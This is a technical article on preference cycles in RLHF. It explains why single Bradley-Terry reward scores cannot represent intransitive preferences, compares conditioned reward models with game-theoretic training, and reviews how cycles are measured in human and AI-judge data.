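# Context-conditioned and multidimensional reward models as a remedy for preference cycles

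## What is a preference cycle, and why can a single reward score not represent one?

In a preference cycle, judges prefer A to B and B to C, but also prefer C to A, so no ranking fits their choices. Economists call such preferences intransitive, and voting theorists have studied them since the eighteenth century. They matter for language models because developers usually convert people's choices between responses into a single numerical score for each response, and such scores can only represent a ranking.

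Researchers have addressed this problem in two ways. Some keep the scores but let them depend on who is judging, the context of the comparison, or the quality the judge has in mind, such as accuracy or brevity. Others drop scores, model the choices between pairs directly, and train the language model as a player in a game. How far the first approach can replace the second depends on what causes the cycles.

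### From comparisons to a reward score

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show judges, who may be people or language models, a prompt with two responses and ask which response is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people recognise a good response far more easily than they can explain what makes it good, which is why developers ask for choices. The developers then fit a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, where a higher number means a better response. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with higher rewards, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. If that training works perfectly, the new probability of a response y is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r(y)),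 where r(y) is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. When β is large, even a small difference in reward between two responses greatly changes their relative probability.

To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that also serves to rank sports teams. For two responses to the same prompt,

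P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind applying the Bradley-Terry formula to human judgments. Every response is assumed to have one fixed utility, which each judge perceives with a personal bias. The difference between the biases for two responses is assumed to follow the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, disagreement between judges is random error around a utility that is the same for all of them.

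Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins more than half its comparisons with B exactly when r(A) > r(B). A cycle would therefore require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because r(A) cannot exceed itself. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) make this argument against reward functions in general in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It holds for any rule under which the higher-scoring option wins more than half the time, and neither more data nor a larger network can remove the contradiction. The Bradley-Terry formula also imposes a stricter condition. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact score exists only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

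### Three consistent groups and one cycle

Nobody has to be confused for a cycle to appear. Take three groups of judges, equally large, who rank three responses as follows.

| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B > C > A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C > A > B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Each group has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) builds the same pattern from three judges who give every response a numerical score. Their pooled preferences again form a cycle, in which two thirds of the judges prefer each response to the next.

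Suppose a developer pools the choices, with every pair coming up equally often, and fits one Bradley-Terry score. Munos and colleagues prove that, for each response, the average win rate predicted by the fitted scores equals the average win rate in the data. A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, an average of 1/2. B and C also average 1/2. Equal scores reproduce these averages, and because the fitting loss is convex, no other scores do (apart from adding the same constant to all three). So r(A) = r(B) = r(C), and the model predicts σ(0) = 50% for every comparison, even though each of the three pairs has a 67% majority in the data.

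A freely fitted Bradley-Terry score ranks responses by their average win rate against the other candidates, which voting theory calls the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first reduce the labels on each pair to the majority's choice, so the score ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. That does not help with the cycle, because each response wins one contest and loses one.

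The tie also depends on how often each pair is shown. Suppose the developer shows the pair A and B twice as often as the other two pairs. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. The model ranks A above C above B, an order that none of the three groups holds, and reverses two of the three majority preferences. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the fitted scores fail to match the preferences exactly, some other mix of sampled responses would have produced different scores.

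Reinforcement learning magnifies any small differences that remain. If group 1 makes up 34% of the judges and the other two groups 33% each, the average win rates become 50.5% for A, 50% for B and 49.5% for C. A language model that maximises the reward with no penalty will answer A every time, although 66% of the judges prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a tiny change in group sizes changes which response is optimal.

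Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced the collapse in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They prompted it to choose a favourite colour from red, green and blue, and drew 2,048 synthetic comparisons from three equal groups whose combined rankings form a cycle. After RLHF, the model named a single colour, green in that run, with probability one. This toy experiment, with one prompt and simulated judges whose preferences never change, confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real preference data contain such cycles.

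### The first response: supply the missing information

The table suggests a repair. The cycle appears only in the bottom row, after pooling, and the rows above it fit three rankings exactly. A conditioned reward model therefore takes an extra input z, which identifies the judge, the group or the context, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula separately for each value of z:

P(A over B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

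For any fixed z, the preferences still cannot form a cycle. But the pooled preferences are an average over the values of z, and an average of rankings can cycle. If z is the group number in the example, the fitted gaps between scores grow large, the prediction for each group approaches 0% or 100%, and the average over the groups approaches the 67% that a single score could not represent. This repair assumes that the data are a mixture of rankings, meaning that each choice comes from one of several consistent rankings, drawn with fixed probabilities.

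It is less obvious what z should contain. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists what a reward model compresses into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and how the framing of the comparison influenced the annotator. Any of these could be the missing variable.

Halpern and colleagues describe two common designs for reward models that vary by judge. One sorts annotators into clusters, by demographics or by the pattern of their choices, and fits a reward to each cluster. The other gives each user a position in a shared low-dimensional space and estimates that position from a few choices. A reward model could also vary by context. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that an answer that suits a comedy show may be wrong for a professional setting, and a judge who has to guess the setting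 may guess differently from one comparison to the next.

The quality being compared may also change from one comparison to the next. A multidimensional reward model scores a response separately on several qualities, and scalarization combines those scores into one number, usually by a weighted sum. The separate scores can explain a cycle only if the weights vary between comparisons, because fixed weights give each response a single score, which cannot represent a cycle.

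*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the idea to the choices of a language model rather than groups of people. The model's pooled answers to repeated comparisons can look incoherent even when they come from two or more coherent orderings.

### The second response: drop the score

A pairwise preference model reads both responses together and outputs P(A over B) directly. It assumes no underlying score, so it can assign 67% to each of the three comparisons in the example. But the language model then has no score to maximize, so training it requires a definition of a good response based only on win rates.

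A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and when one exists it is a natural target. But the response with the highest reward score may not be the Condorcet winner, even when there is no cycle. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2. But red wins 7 individual comparisons in total and blue only 6, so the Borda rule picks red, as did the model they trained with RLHF. Some of the gain from abandoning reward scores may therefore be unrelated to cycles.

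The three-group example has no Condorcet winner. A model that always answers A loses to a rival that always answers C, in the eyes of two thirds of the judges, and the same fate awaits any other fixed answer. The way out is to randomise. Consider a model that answers A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, against a rival that always answers A. A third of the time the responses are identical and each side gets half a win. A third of the time it is B against A, which B wins with probability 1/3, and a third of the time it is C against A, which C wins with probability 2/3. The total is

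1/3 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) = 1/2.

By symmetry, the result is the same against B and C, and therefore against any mixture of the three, so no rival beats this mix more than half the time.

No other mix has this property. Suppose a mix gives A, B and C with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). To hold even against a rival that always answers A, it needs p(C) ≥ p(B), because C beats A and B loses to A. Likewise, it needs p(A) ≥ p(C) to hold even against B, and p(B) ≥ p(A) to hold even against C. Together these conditions give p(C) ≥ p(B) ≥ p(A) ≥ p(C), so all three probabilities must be equal.

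Such a mix is a maximal lottery. Writers on machine learning also call it a von Neumann winner, and Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, identify both with a Nash equilibrium. In the underlying game, two players each choose a probability mix of responses and try to produce the response that judges prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, even when preferences form a cycle. If there is a strict Condorcet winner, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response.

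Game-theoretic training tries to bring a language model to this equilibrium, typically by having it compete against its own outputs. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma this way on their cyclic data, the model named each colour about 33% of the time.

Modelling preferences without a score takes more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares the two kinds of estimator on K responses with n annotations for every pair. A response's estimated score draws on all K − 1 comparisons that involve it, while an unrestricted pairwise estimate uses only the n annotations for its own pair. This comparison favours scores because it assumes that the true preferences come from one. A neural network that reads both responses will also share some information between pairs, which reduces its disadvantage. Even so, the result is a reason to keep scores wherever they fit.

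### Two kinds of benefit

A remedy for cycles can improve predictions of what judges prefer without producing a better language model. Developers train reward models for accuracy on comparisons and then use them to train language models, which is why Lambert calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Halpern and colleagues likewise hold that a reward model matters only through the behaviour it leads to.

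In the three-group example it is possible to work out both benefits exactly.

| Method | Accuracy on comparisons | What the trained model answers | Lowest win rate against a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 50% | one arbitrary response | 33% |
| Pairwise preference model | 67% | A, B and C, a third each | 50% |
| Conditioned reward, group known | 100% | each group's favourite | 83% |

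The last row applies only if the user's group is known at the time of answering. Without that information, a conditioned model can only average over the groups, and its accuracy falls back to 67%.

An ordinary evaluation could easily miss the difference between the first two rows. If judges compare the one-third mix with a model that always answers A, each side wins half the time, so the game-theoretic training seems to have brought no benefit. The mix does better than the A-only model only against a rival that answers C. Often, the training will offer no advantage. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports that in 73.8% of samples of 64 candidate responses, the candidate with the highest average win rate also beat every other candidate, so the equilibrium was that response. The remaining 26.2% may not all contain a cycle among the leading candidates, because a Condorcet winner does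 not always have the highest average win rate, as blue shows in the colour example.

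## How common are preference cycles, and how are they told apart from noise?

To find a cycle, researchers need three judgments about the same prompt, comparing A with B, B with C, and C with A. Two judgments are not enough, because some ranking always fits them. Checking triples is sufficient if no comparison is an exact tie, because every longer cycle then contains a cycle of three, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Then A, B and C form a cycle if C beats A, and A, C and D form one if A beats C. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

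Researchers should also collect each judgment several times, since a single answer may be a slip. Public datasets rarely meet all these requirements. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) draws on earlier collections to assemble 1.3 million human choices between long answers to about 300,000 questions. One of these collections, SHP-2, comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange. It labels comment A as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher vote score. Each comment has only one vote score, so these labels cannot form a cycle.

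Other datasets have different gaps. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judges each competitor's answers against those of one fixed baseline model, never against another competitor's. PRISM and PluriHarms, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined in *Position*, contain numerical ratings.

| Collection | Type of judgment | Can a cycle appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Choice between two responses | Only if the same prompt recurs |
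| SHP-2 | Choices derived from vote scores | No |
| AlpacaEval | Each model against one baseline | No |
| PRISM | Ratings of responses | Only after pooling raters |
| PluriHarms | Ratings of how harmful prompts are | Only after pooling raters |

One person's ratings always give a ranking, perhaps with ties, but the majority preference among several raters can still be cyclic. None of these five collections directly measures cycles in human preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues add that in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person seldom judges the same output twice.

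### Four measures

The simplest measure is the share of triples that form a cycle. The share of prompts without a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response head-to-head, matters more for training. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses, three of which form a cycle while the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. Game-theoretic training would settle on the fourth response despite the cycle.

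The other two measures use the size of each majority. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the result depends on how often A beats C.

| A beats C | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 78% | One Bradley-Terry score fits all three rates |
| Any other rate of at least 70% | No such score fits exactly, but strong stochastic transitivity holds |
| 50% to just under 70% | Strong stochastic transitivity fails, but there is no cycle |
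| Under 50% | A cycle |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is higher (here 70%). Preferences that violate this are hard to fit with scores but may still have a ranking.

The fourth measure, HodgeRank, uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which sum to zero around every loop when a Bradley-Terry score fits exactly. It splits the observed log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part that circulates around the loop. With three equally sampled pairs, the cyclic part of each pair's log-odds is the sum around the loop divided by three. If A beats C only 40% of the time, the split is as follows.

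| Comparison | Rate | Log-odds | Cyclic part | Score part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.847 | 0.553 | 0.295 |
| B over C | 60% | 0.405 | 0.553 | −0.147 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.405 | 0.553 | −0.147 |

The scores are 0.147 for A, 0 for C and −0.147 for B. The cyclic part accounts for 88% of the sum of squared log-odds, and the scores account for only 12%. The cyclic part can be nonzero even when there is no cycle. For example, if A instead beat C 60% of the time, the cyclic part would be 0.282 per pair.

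### How many cycles random error produces

A judge who compares three responses in pairs and flips a coin each time produces one of eight equally likely patterns. Two of them are cycles, so chance alone gives a cycle rate of 25%. Many datasets offer no way to record a tie, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people who must choose between equally good responses pick at random. Under that assumption, three equally good responses would form a cycle a quarter of the time, even though nobody has a cyclic preference.

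A judge with a firm ranking also produces some cycles by mistake. Suppose the judge ranks A over B over C and errs with probability e, independently in each comparison. A cycle appears if the judge errs only on A against C, which has probability e(1 − e)², or errs on both of the other comparisons but not on that one, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is e(1 − e), so an error rate of 5% produces cycles in just under 5% of triples.

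Repeating comparisons helps separate real cycles from noise. Under the same assumptions, two judgments of the same pair disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), exactly twice the rate of cycles expected from error alone. If a judge contradicts itself on 10% of repeated comparisons, error should produce cycles in about 5% of triples, and a much higher rate would point to real cycles. This estimate is rough because close comparisons attract more errors than easy ones. Repetition also misses errors that recur every time. For example, a judge may consistently favour whichever response comes first, and researchers have to switch the order to detect this.

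Establishing a particular cycle takes a lot of data. With 100 independent judgments per pair, the standard error on a rate near 50% is five percentage points, so a 60% majority is only two standard errors from a tie. Each of the three majorities in the cycle must be distinguishable from a tie. A set of 64 responses contains 41,664 triples, so searching them all will turn up some apparent cycles by chance.

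### Measurements on AI judges

Jahan and colleagues tested three language models as judges of long answers. They asked each model about each pair three times at a sampling temperature of zero and took the majority answer. The table's last column gives the error rate at which a judge with a firm ranking would produce the same share of cycles, according to the formula above.

| Judge | Agreement with human choices | Cyclic triples | Error rate that would suffice |
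|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 4.7% | 5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.4% | 12.2% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 68.3% | 15.3% | 19% |

Even the highest rate could therefore come from a consistent ranking with a moderate number of mistakes. The error rates needed may be even lower. Jahan and colleagues class a triple as untestable if one response wins both of its comparisons, because the third comparison cannot then complete a cycle. If their percentages exclude every triple in which the first two comparisons rule out a cycle, error rates of about 2% to 6% would be enough, and a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 50% of the counted triples instead of 25%.

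The cycle rates differ by a factor of three while agreement with people hardly differs, so consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. Sensitivity to answer order may explain part of the difference in cycle rates. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by half a percentage point, while Llama's fell by 1.7 points and Gemini's by 2.0. The judges rank in the same order by cycle rate, but three judges are too few to establish a relationship. Jahan and colleagues give no cycle rate for the human choices.

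In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare other models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. To control for answer order, they showed each judge every pair twice in each order and averaged the four resulting probabilities. They examined four trios of models, some close in quality and others far apart.

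With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions gave non-transitive results, depending on which three models were compared. But this count treats any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and it includes patterns that are not cycles, such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. Without the tie band, the rates fall to between 0.25% and 2.9%. The trio of nearly equal models had the highest rate under both definitions.

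GPT-3.5-Turbo shows why a low cycle rate can mislead. Its cycle rates were 21% to 23% with the tie band but at most 2% without it. Xu and colleagues found that its choices depended mostly on the order of the answers, so averaging the two orders left many results near 50%. They suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, determined the remaining differences. Such a bias ranks the responses without cycles. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* similarly notes that a Bradley-Terry reward model can exactly fit a habit of choosing concise answers or familiar formats, even where that habit reverses the choice a careful judge would make.

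The evidence for genuine cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments is weak. When it compared the three nearly equal models, its preferences on 217 instructions stayed the same in all three comparisons after the order of the responses was changed. Only one of those 217 instructions produced a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and attribute the remaining cycles to criteria that shift when responses are close in quality. A single case is hardly enough to support that explanation. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its choices less dependent on order, but increased the number of cycles from 23 to 47.

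The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. None of the 1,140 trios among their 20 models formed a cycle in the overall win rates. When they kept only one randomly chosen judge call per comparison, one cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen. This cycle is most likely noise, since it disappears when all four judge calls are used.

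Averaging did not remove smaller deviations from a single score. GPT-4-Turbo, also one of the competitors, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry scores would then predict a 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude, but it won 72%. Xu and colleagues call this soft non-transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity still holds, so by the measures above the deviation is milder than the name suggests. These figures include no judge newer than Gemini 2.5, so the rates for current judges may differ.

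### Inconsistent people are not necessarily cyclic

People sometimes contradict their own ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. In 19.9% of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms the figure was 35.7% of 673 pairs, but the similarity standard was looser, and some of the paired prompts differed in how harmful they were. Among pairs with equivalent meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

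These figures measure instability, which can occur without a cyclic preference. Someone who rates a reply 10 on Monday and 100 on Friday still has a ranking of replies on each day. Someone who always picks A over B for accuracy, B over C for brevity and C over A for tone has a cycle, but repeating the comparisons won't reveal it because their answers stay the same. Instability can also create apparent cycles if a person's ranking changes between the three choices.

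Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a kind of disagreement that consistency checks cannot detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each applies their own standard consistently, but their pooled choices could still form a cycle like the one in the three-group example. Discarding inconsistent annotators would not remove that cycle.

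Removing inconsistent annotators would also change the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency in these data is therefore not just symmetrical noise that averages out.

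### Treating cycles as label errors

Developers who clean preference data usually regard cycles as a defect. *ELSPR* (2025) uses tournament graphs, in which arrows run from winner to loser, to remove non-transitive preferences from the data that train AI judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, with far more data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained a family of Bradley-Terry reward models on the 26 million they kept. They attribute cycles to near ties, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and conflicts between groups of annotators.

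Three steps in their method are relevant to cycles. Language models first label each pair for objectivity and controversy. The researchers then find and relabel pairs similar to those the current reward model gets wrong. Finally, they train a "gold" reward model on human-verified labels. One filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with this gold model and with either the best current reward model or the language-model judges.

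The gold model assigns each response a single score, so it must disagree with at least one of the three labels in any cycle. The filter therefore breaks every cycle, whatever caused it. This is the desired result for near ties and mistakes, but when a cycle comes from groups with different rankings, the filter deletes some people's actual preferences.

Results from Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that labeling mistakes are common. When they reversed the labels on pairs their filters had rejected and added those pairs to the training data, their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They call this finding purely empirical and concede that their annotation rules may not fully capture minority preferences. They do not report how many cycles they removed.

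Their data allow a rough estimate of how often human error alone would produce cycles. Annotators working without AI tools agreed with the verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. If the verified labels are correct and mistakes are independent, such annotators would produce cycles in 15% to 18% of triples even if they all shared one ranking. If the verified labels are wrong as often as the annotators are, the range is 10% to 12%. These figures are approximate, since some of the disagreement on subjective pairs surely reflects differences in taste. Even so, a study that found cycles in 10% of triples, with a person judging each pair once, would not have shown that anyone's preferences were cyclic.

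### Do cycles become inevitable as responses multiply?

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable. If there is a cycle, no reward can always give the majority's choice the higher score. They prove in their first theorem that such a reward does exist if there are no cycles and no exact ties.

Their next theorems estimate how often cycles arise when people's rankings are random. In the simplest version, called impartial culture in voting theory, each labeler draws one of the possible rankings with equal probability. In the more general Luce model, every response has a positive weight. A labeler draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With n responses, at least three labelers and weights within fixed limits, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁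 and c₂ are positive constants.

If three labelers each rank three responses at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, a probability of 1/18. If a longer list of n responses is divided into separate triples, each triple has an independent 1/18 chance of forming a cycle, so the probability that none does is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability that a cycle exists is therefore at least about 70% with 63 responses and more than 99% with 300.

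By the theorem, a cycle almost certainly exists somewhere when there are many responses, but the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 1/18, or 5.6%, however many there are. A reward model can therefore still order most pairs correctly. A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses n grows, though much more slowly. Liu, Long and colleagues show that with three labelers its probability falls roughly as 1/√n.

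Many of these cycles also come from small samples. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen labeler prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r = ln λ. If the weights differ, a single score per response represents the preferences of the population as a whole, and cycles appear only because a limited number of labelers vote. For a fixed set of responses, recruiting more labelers would eventually remove them. The cycles are real only if those few labelers are the entire group whose preferences matter.

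Liu, Long and colleagues call impartial culture, the assumption that voters rank options at random, strong and possibly unrealistic, and the AlpacaEval results support that doubt. Under this assumption, a classic result in voting theory is that three options form a cycle about 8.8% of the time when the electorate is very large. If each instruction counts as a voter, about 100 of the 1,140 trios of models should have formed cycles, but Xu and colleagues found none. Real responses often differ in ways that most judges recognise. In the Skywork data, language models rated 74% of the pairs as low in controversy.

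But the 20 models differed widely in quality, while the responses a developer compares during training often come from a single model and are similar. Both cycles and errors are most likely among similar responses. If people choose each of two such responses half the time, it can mean that nobody has a preference, or that two equally large groups have firm and opposite ones. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases, because only people without a preference are likely to change their answers.

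## Which cycles can conditioning explain, and which can it not?

Repeated judgments can show that a cycle is real, but not whether a conditioned reward model can explain it. That depends on whether anyone recorded the condition under which each judge chose and, if nobody did, on the size of the majorities in the cycle.

### Cycles under a recorded condition

Suppose the extra input z is the judge's identity. The model then gives each judge a single ranking of the responses to a prompt, so it cannot represent a judge who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on the same prompt. If there are no exact ties, the theorem of Liu and colleagues, applied to each judge separately, implies that a reward conditioned on the judge can get the direction of every preference right exactly when no individual judge has a cycle.

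The Bradley-Terry formula also implies strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter requirement. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this requirement on seven language models. Each model chose repeatedly between items from sets of 50, such as jokes or the possible victims of a runaway car, and saw every pair in four wordings and both orders. If changes in wording or order had caused the violations, the violations should have disappeared when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately. Significant violations remained for every model on every dataset. A Bradley-Terry reward conditioned on wording and order would therefore still misrepresent these choices, although some of them may follow a ranking.

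A failure like this shows only that the recorded condition is inadequate. A judge whose choices fit no single ranking may have had a different reader in mind each time, and a finer condition might restore consistency. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give an example in *Transitivity of Preferences*. A student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three weekdays. Her ranking is A > B > C on Mondays, B > C > A on Wednesdays and C > A > B on Fridays. The three groups in the earlier example had these same rankings, but here one person holds all three at different times. Sorting her choices by weekday removes the cycle.

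### How strong a cycle can a hidden condition produce?

A student who knew only the three pooled rates, and not the timetable, could still rule out some explanations. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because accepting all three or rejecting all three would create a cycle. The rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B agree with two statements, and the other three rankings agree with one.

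Now suppose that each choice comes from a ranking drawn at random, with the same probabilities for every pair. The average number of agreements must then lie between 1 and 2:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The upper limit is the triangle inequality, and the lower limit is the same condition for the reverse cycle. Psychologists often write the triangle inequality as P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, which is equivalent when judges must choose one of the two options.

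In the three-group example, the majorities of 2/3 on each comparison add up to 2, which is exactly the limit. A cycle with 90% on each comparison adds up to 2.7, so no mixture of consistent judges can produce it. If a share c of the judgments comes from people who themselves hold the cycle, the sum can be at most 3c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + c. A sum of 2.7 therefore means that at least 70% of the judgments come from such people.

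For three responses, a mixture of rankings can produce any rates within the limits. The cycle in the HodgeRank example has rates of 70%, 60% and 60%, which sum to 1.9. This mixture reproduces all three rates: 30% A > B > C, 20% B > C > A, 40% C > A > B and 10% B > A > C. A mixture can therefore explain the cycle completely, even though the cyclic part made up 88% of the squared log-odds. Other mixtures would fit equally well. The rates determine the mixture only when the sum is exactly 2, because every judgment must then come from one of the three rankings that agree with two of the cycle's three preferences.

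If each majority in a three-response cycle were equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, only one cycle in six would satisfy the limit. Any cycle that satisfies it must have at least one majority no larger than two thirds. Longer cycles can have larger majorities, because a ranking can agree with all but one of the comparisons in a cycle of any length. For example, if ten equal groups rank ten responses in the same circular order, but each group starts at a different response, every response beats the next one in the circle with 90% of the vote.

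The inequality can also fail without a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices follow the ranking A > B > C, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. Any mixture of rankings that matched the first two rates would have to put A over C at least 80% of the time. This adviser therefore could not have been consistent on every occasion, although the first adviser, whose choices look cyclic, could have been.

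### Noisy judges obey the same limit

Each judge in this derivation follows a ranking without error, whereas a Bradley-Terry model allows mistakes. The mistakes do not extend the limit. Write a, b and c for e^r(A), e^r(B) and e^r(C), so that P(A over B) = a/(a + b). Adding the same positive number to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it larger, and therefore

a/(a + b) < (a + c)/(a + b + c).

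The same step gives b/(b + c) < (b + a)/(a + b + c) and c/(c + a) < (c + b)/(a + b + c). The three right-hand sides add up to 2, so the three probabilities add up to less than 2. Averaging any number of Bradley-Terry models keeps the sum below 2. The sum approaches 2 only when the gaps between the scores become very large.

Random guessing does not help either, because a coin flip on each comparison contributes 1.5. The model in *Multiple latent orderings* combines several Bradley-Terry components with a chance of guessing at random, so its cycles also stay within the limit. A developer who finds a cycle of three 90% majorities among judges who all compared the same pairs should not expect a better fit from adding components.

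### Six or more responses

For up to five responses, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the preference rates if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality in both directions. With six responses, every triple can satisfy it even though no such mixture exists.

Suppose judges compare six responses, P1, P2, P3, Q1, Q2 and Q3. All judges prefer each Q to the two Ps with a different number, so Q1 beats P2 and P3, for example, and they split evenly on every other pair. The preference rates around any cycle of three responses then add up to at most 2. But a consistent judge who prefers P1 to Q1 must rank Q2 > P1 > Q1 > P2, and therefore prefers Q2 to P2 and, by the same reasoning, Q3 to P3. A consistent judge can thus prefer the P to the Q with the same number in at most one of the three cases, so the rates of these three preferences can add up to at most 1. An even split on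 each makes them add up to 1.5, so no group of consistent judges can produce these rates.

This is an example of a fence inequality. Mathematicians represent each ranking as a point whose coordinates record the winner of each pair. Mixtures of rankings then fill a solid with flat faces, called the linear ordering polytope. *Facets of the Linear Ordering Polytope* (Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt, 1985) proves that some of these faces correspond to triangle inequalities, some to fence inequalities, and others to a family named after the Möbius ladder. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes* (2017) notes that the complete list of faces is known only for small numbers of options.

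Six responses have 720 possible rankings, so a computer can search for weights on them that reproduce the rates. With 64 responses, there are about 10^89 rankings, too many to search directly. For sets of that size, checking triples can rule out a mixture but cannot confirm one.

### The dispute over Tversky's gamblers

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether hidden changes of preference explain the cycles of individual people. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues describe and reanalyse it in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024). Tversky used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when the chances were far apart, which can create a cycle. Eighteen students took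 a pretest, and the eight whose answers fitted this pattern went on to the main experiment. Each chose between all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, over five weekly sessions. Tversky concluded that five of the eight had significant cycles in their majority choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that taking the majority of one person's choices also pools preferences, across occasions rather than people. Such pooling can create a cycle, as in the example of the adviser with the three teaching days, so they test the triangle inequality instead. Five gambles form ten triples with two directions each, which gives 20 inequalities, and no others are needed for five options. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain.

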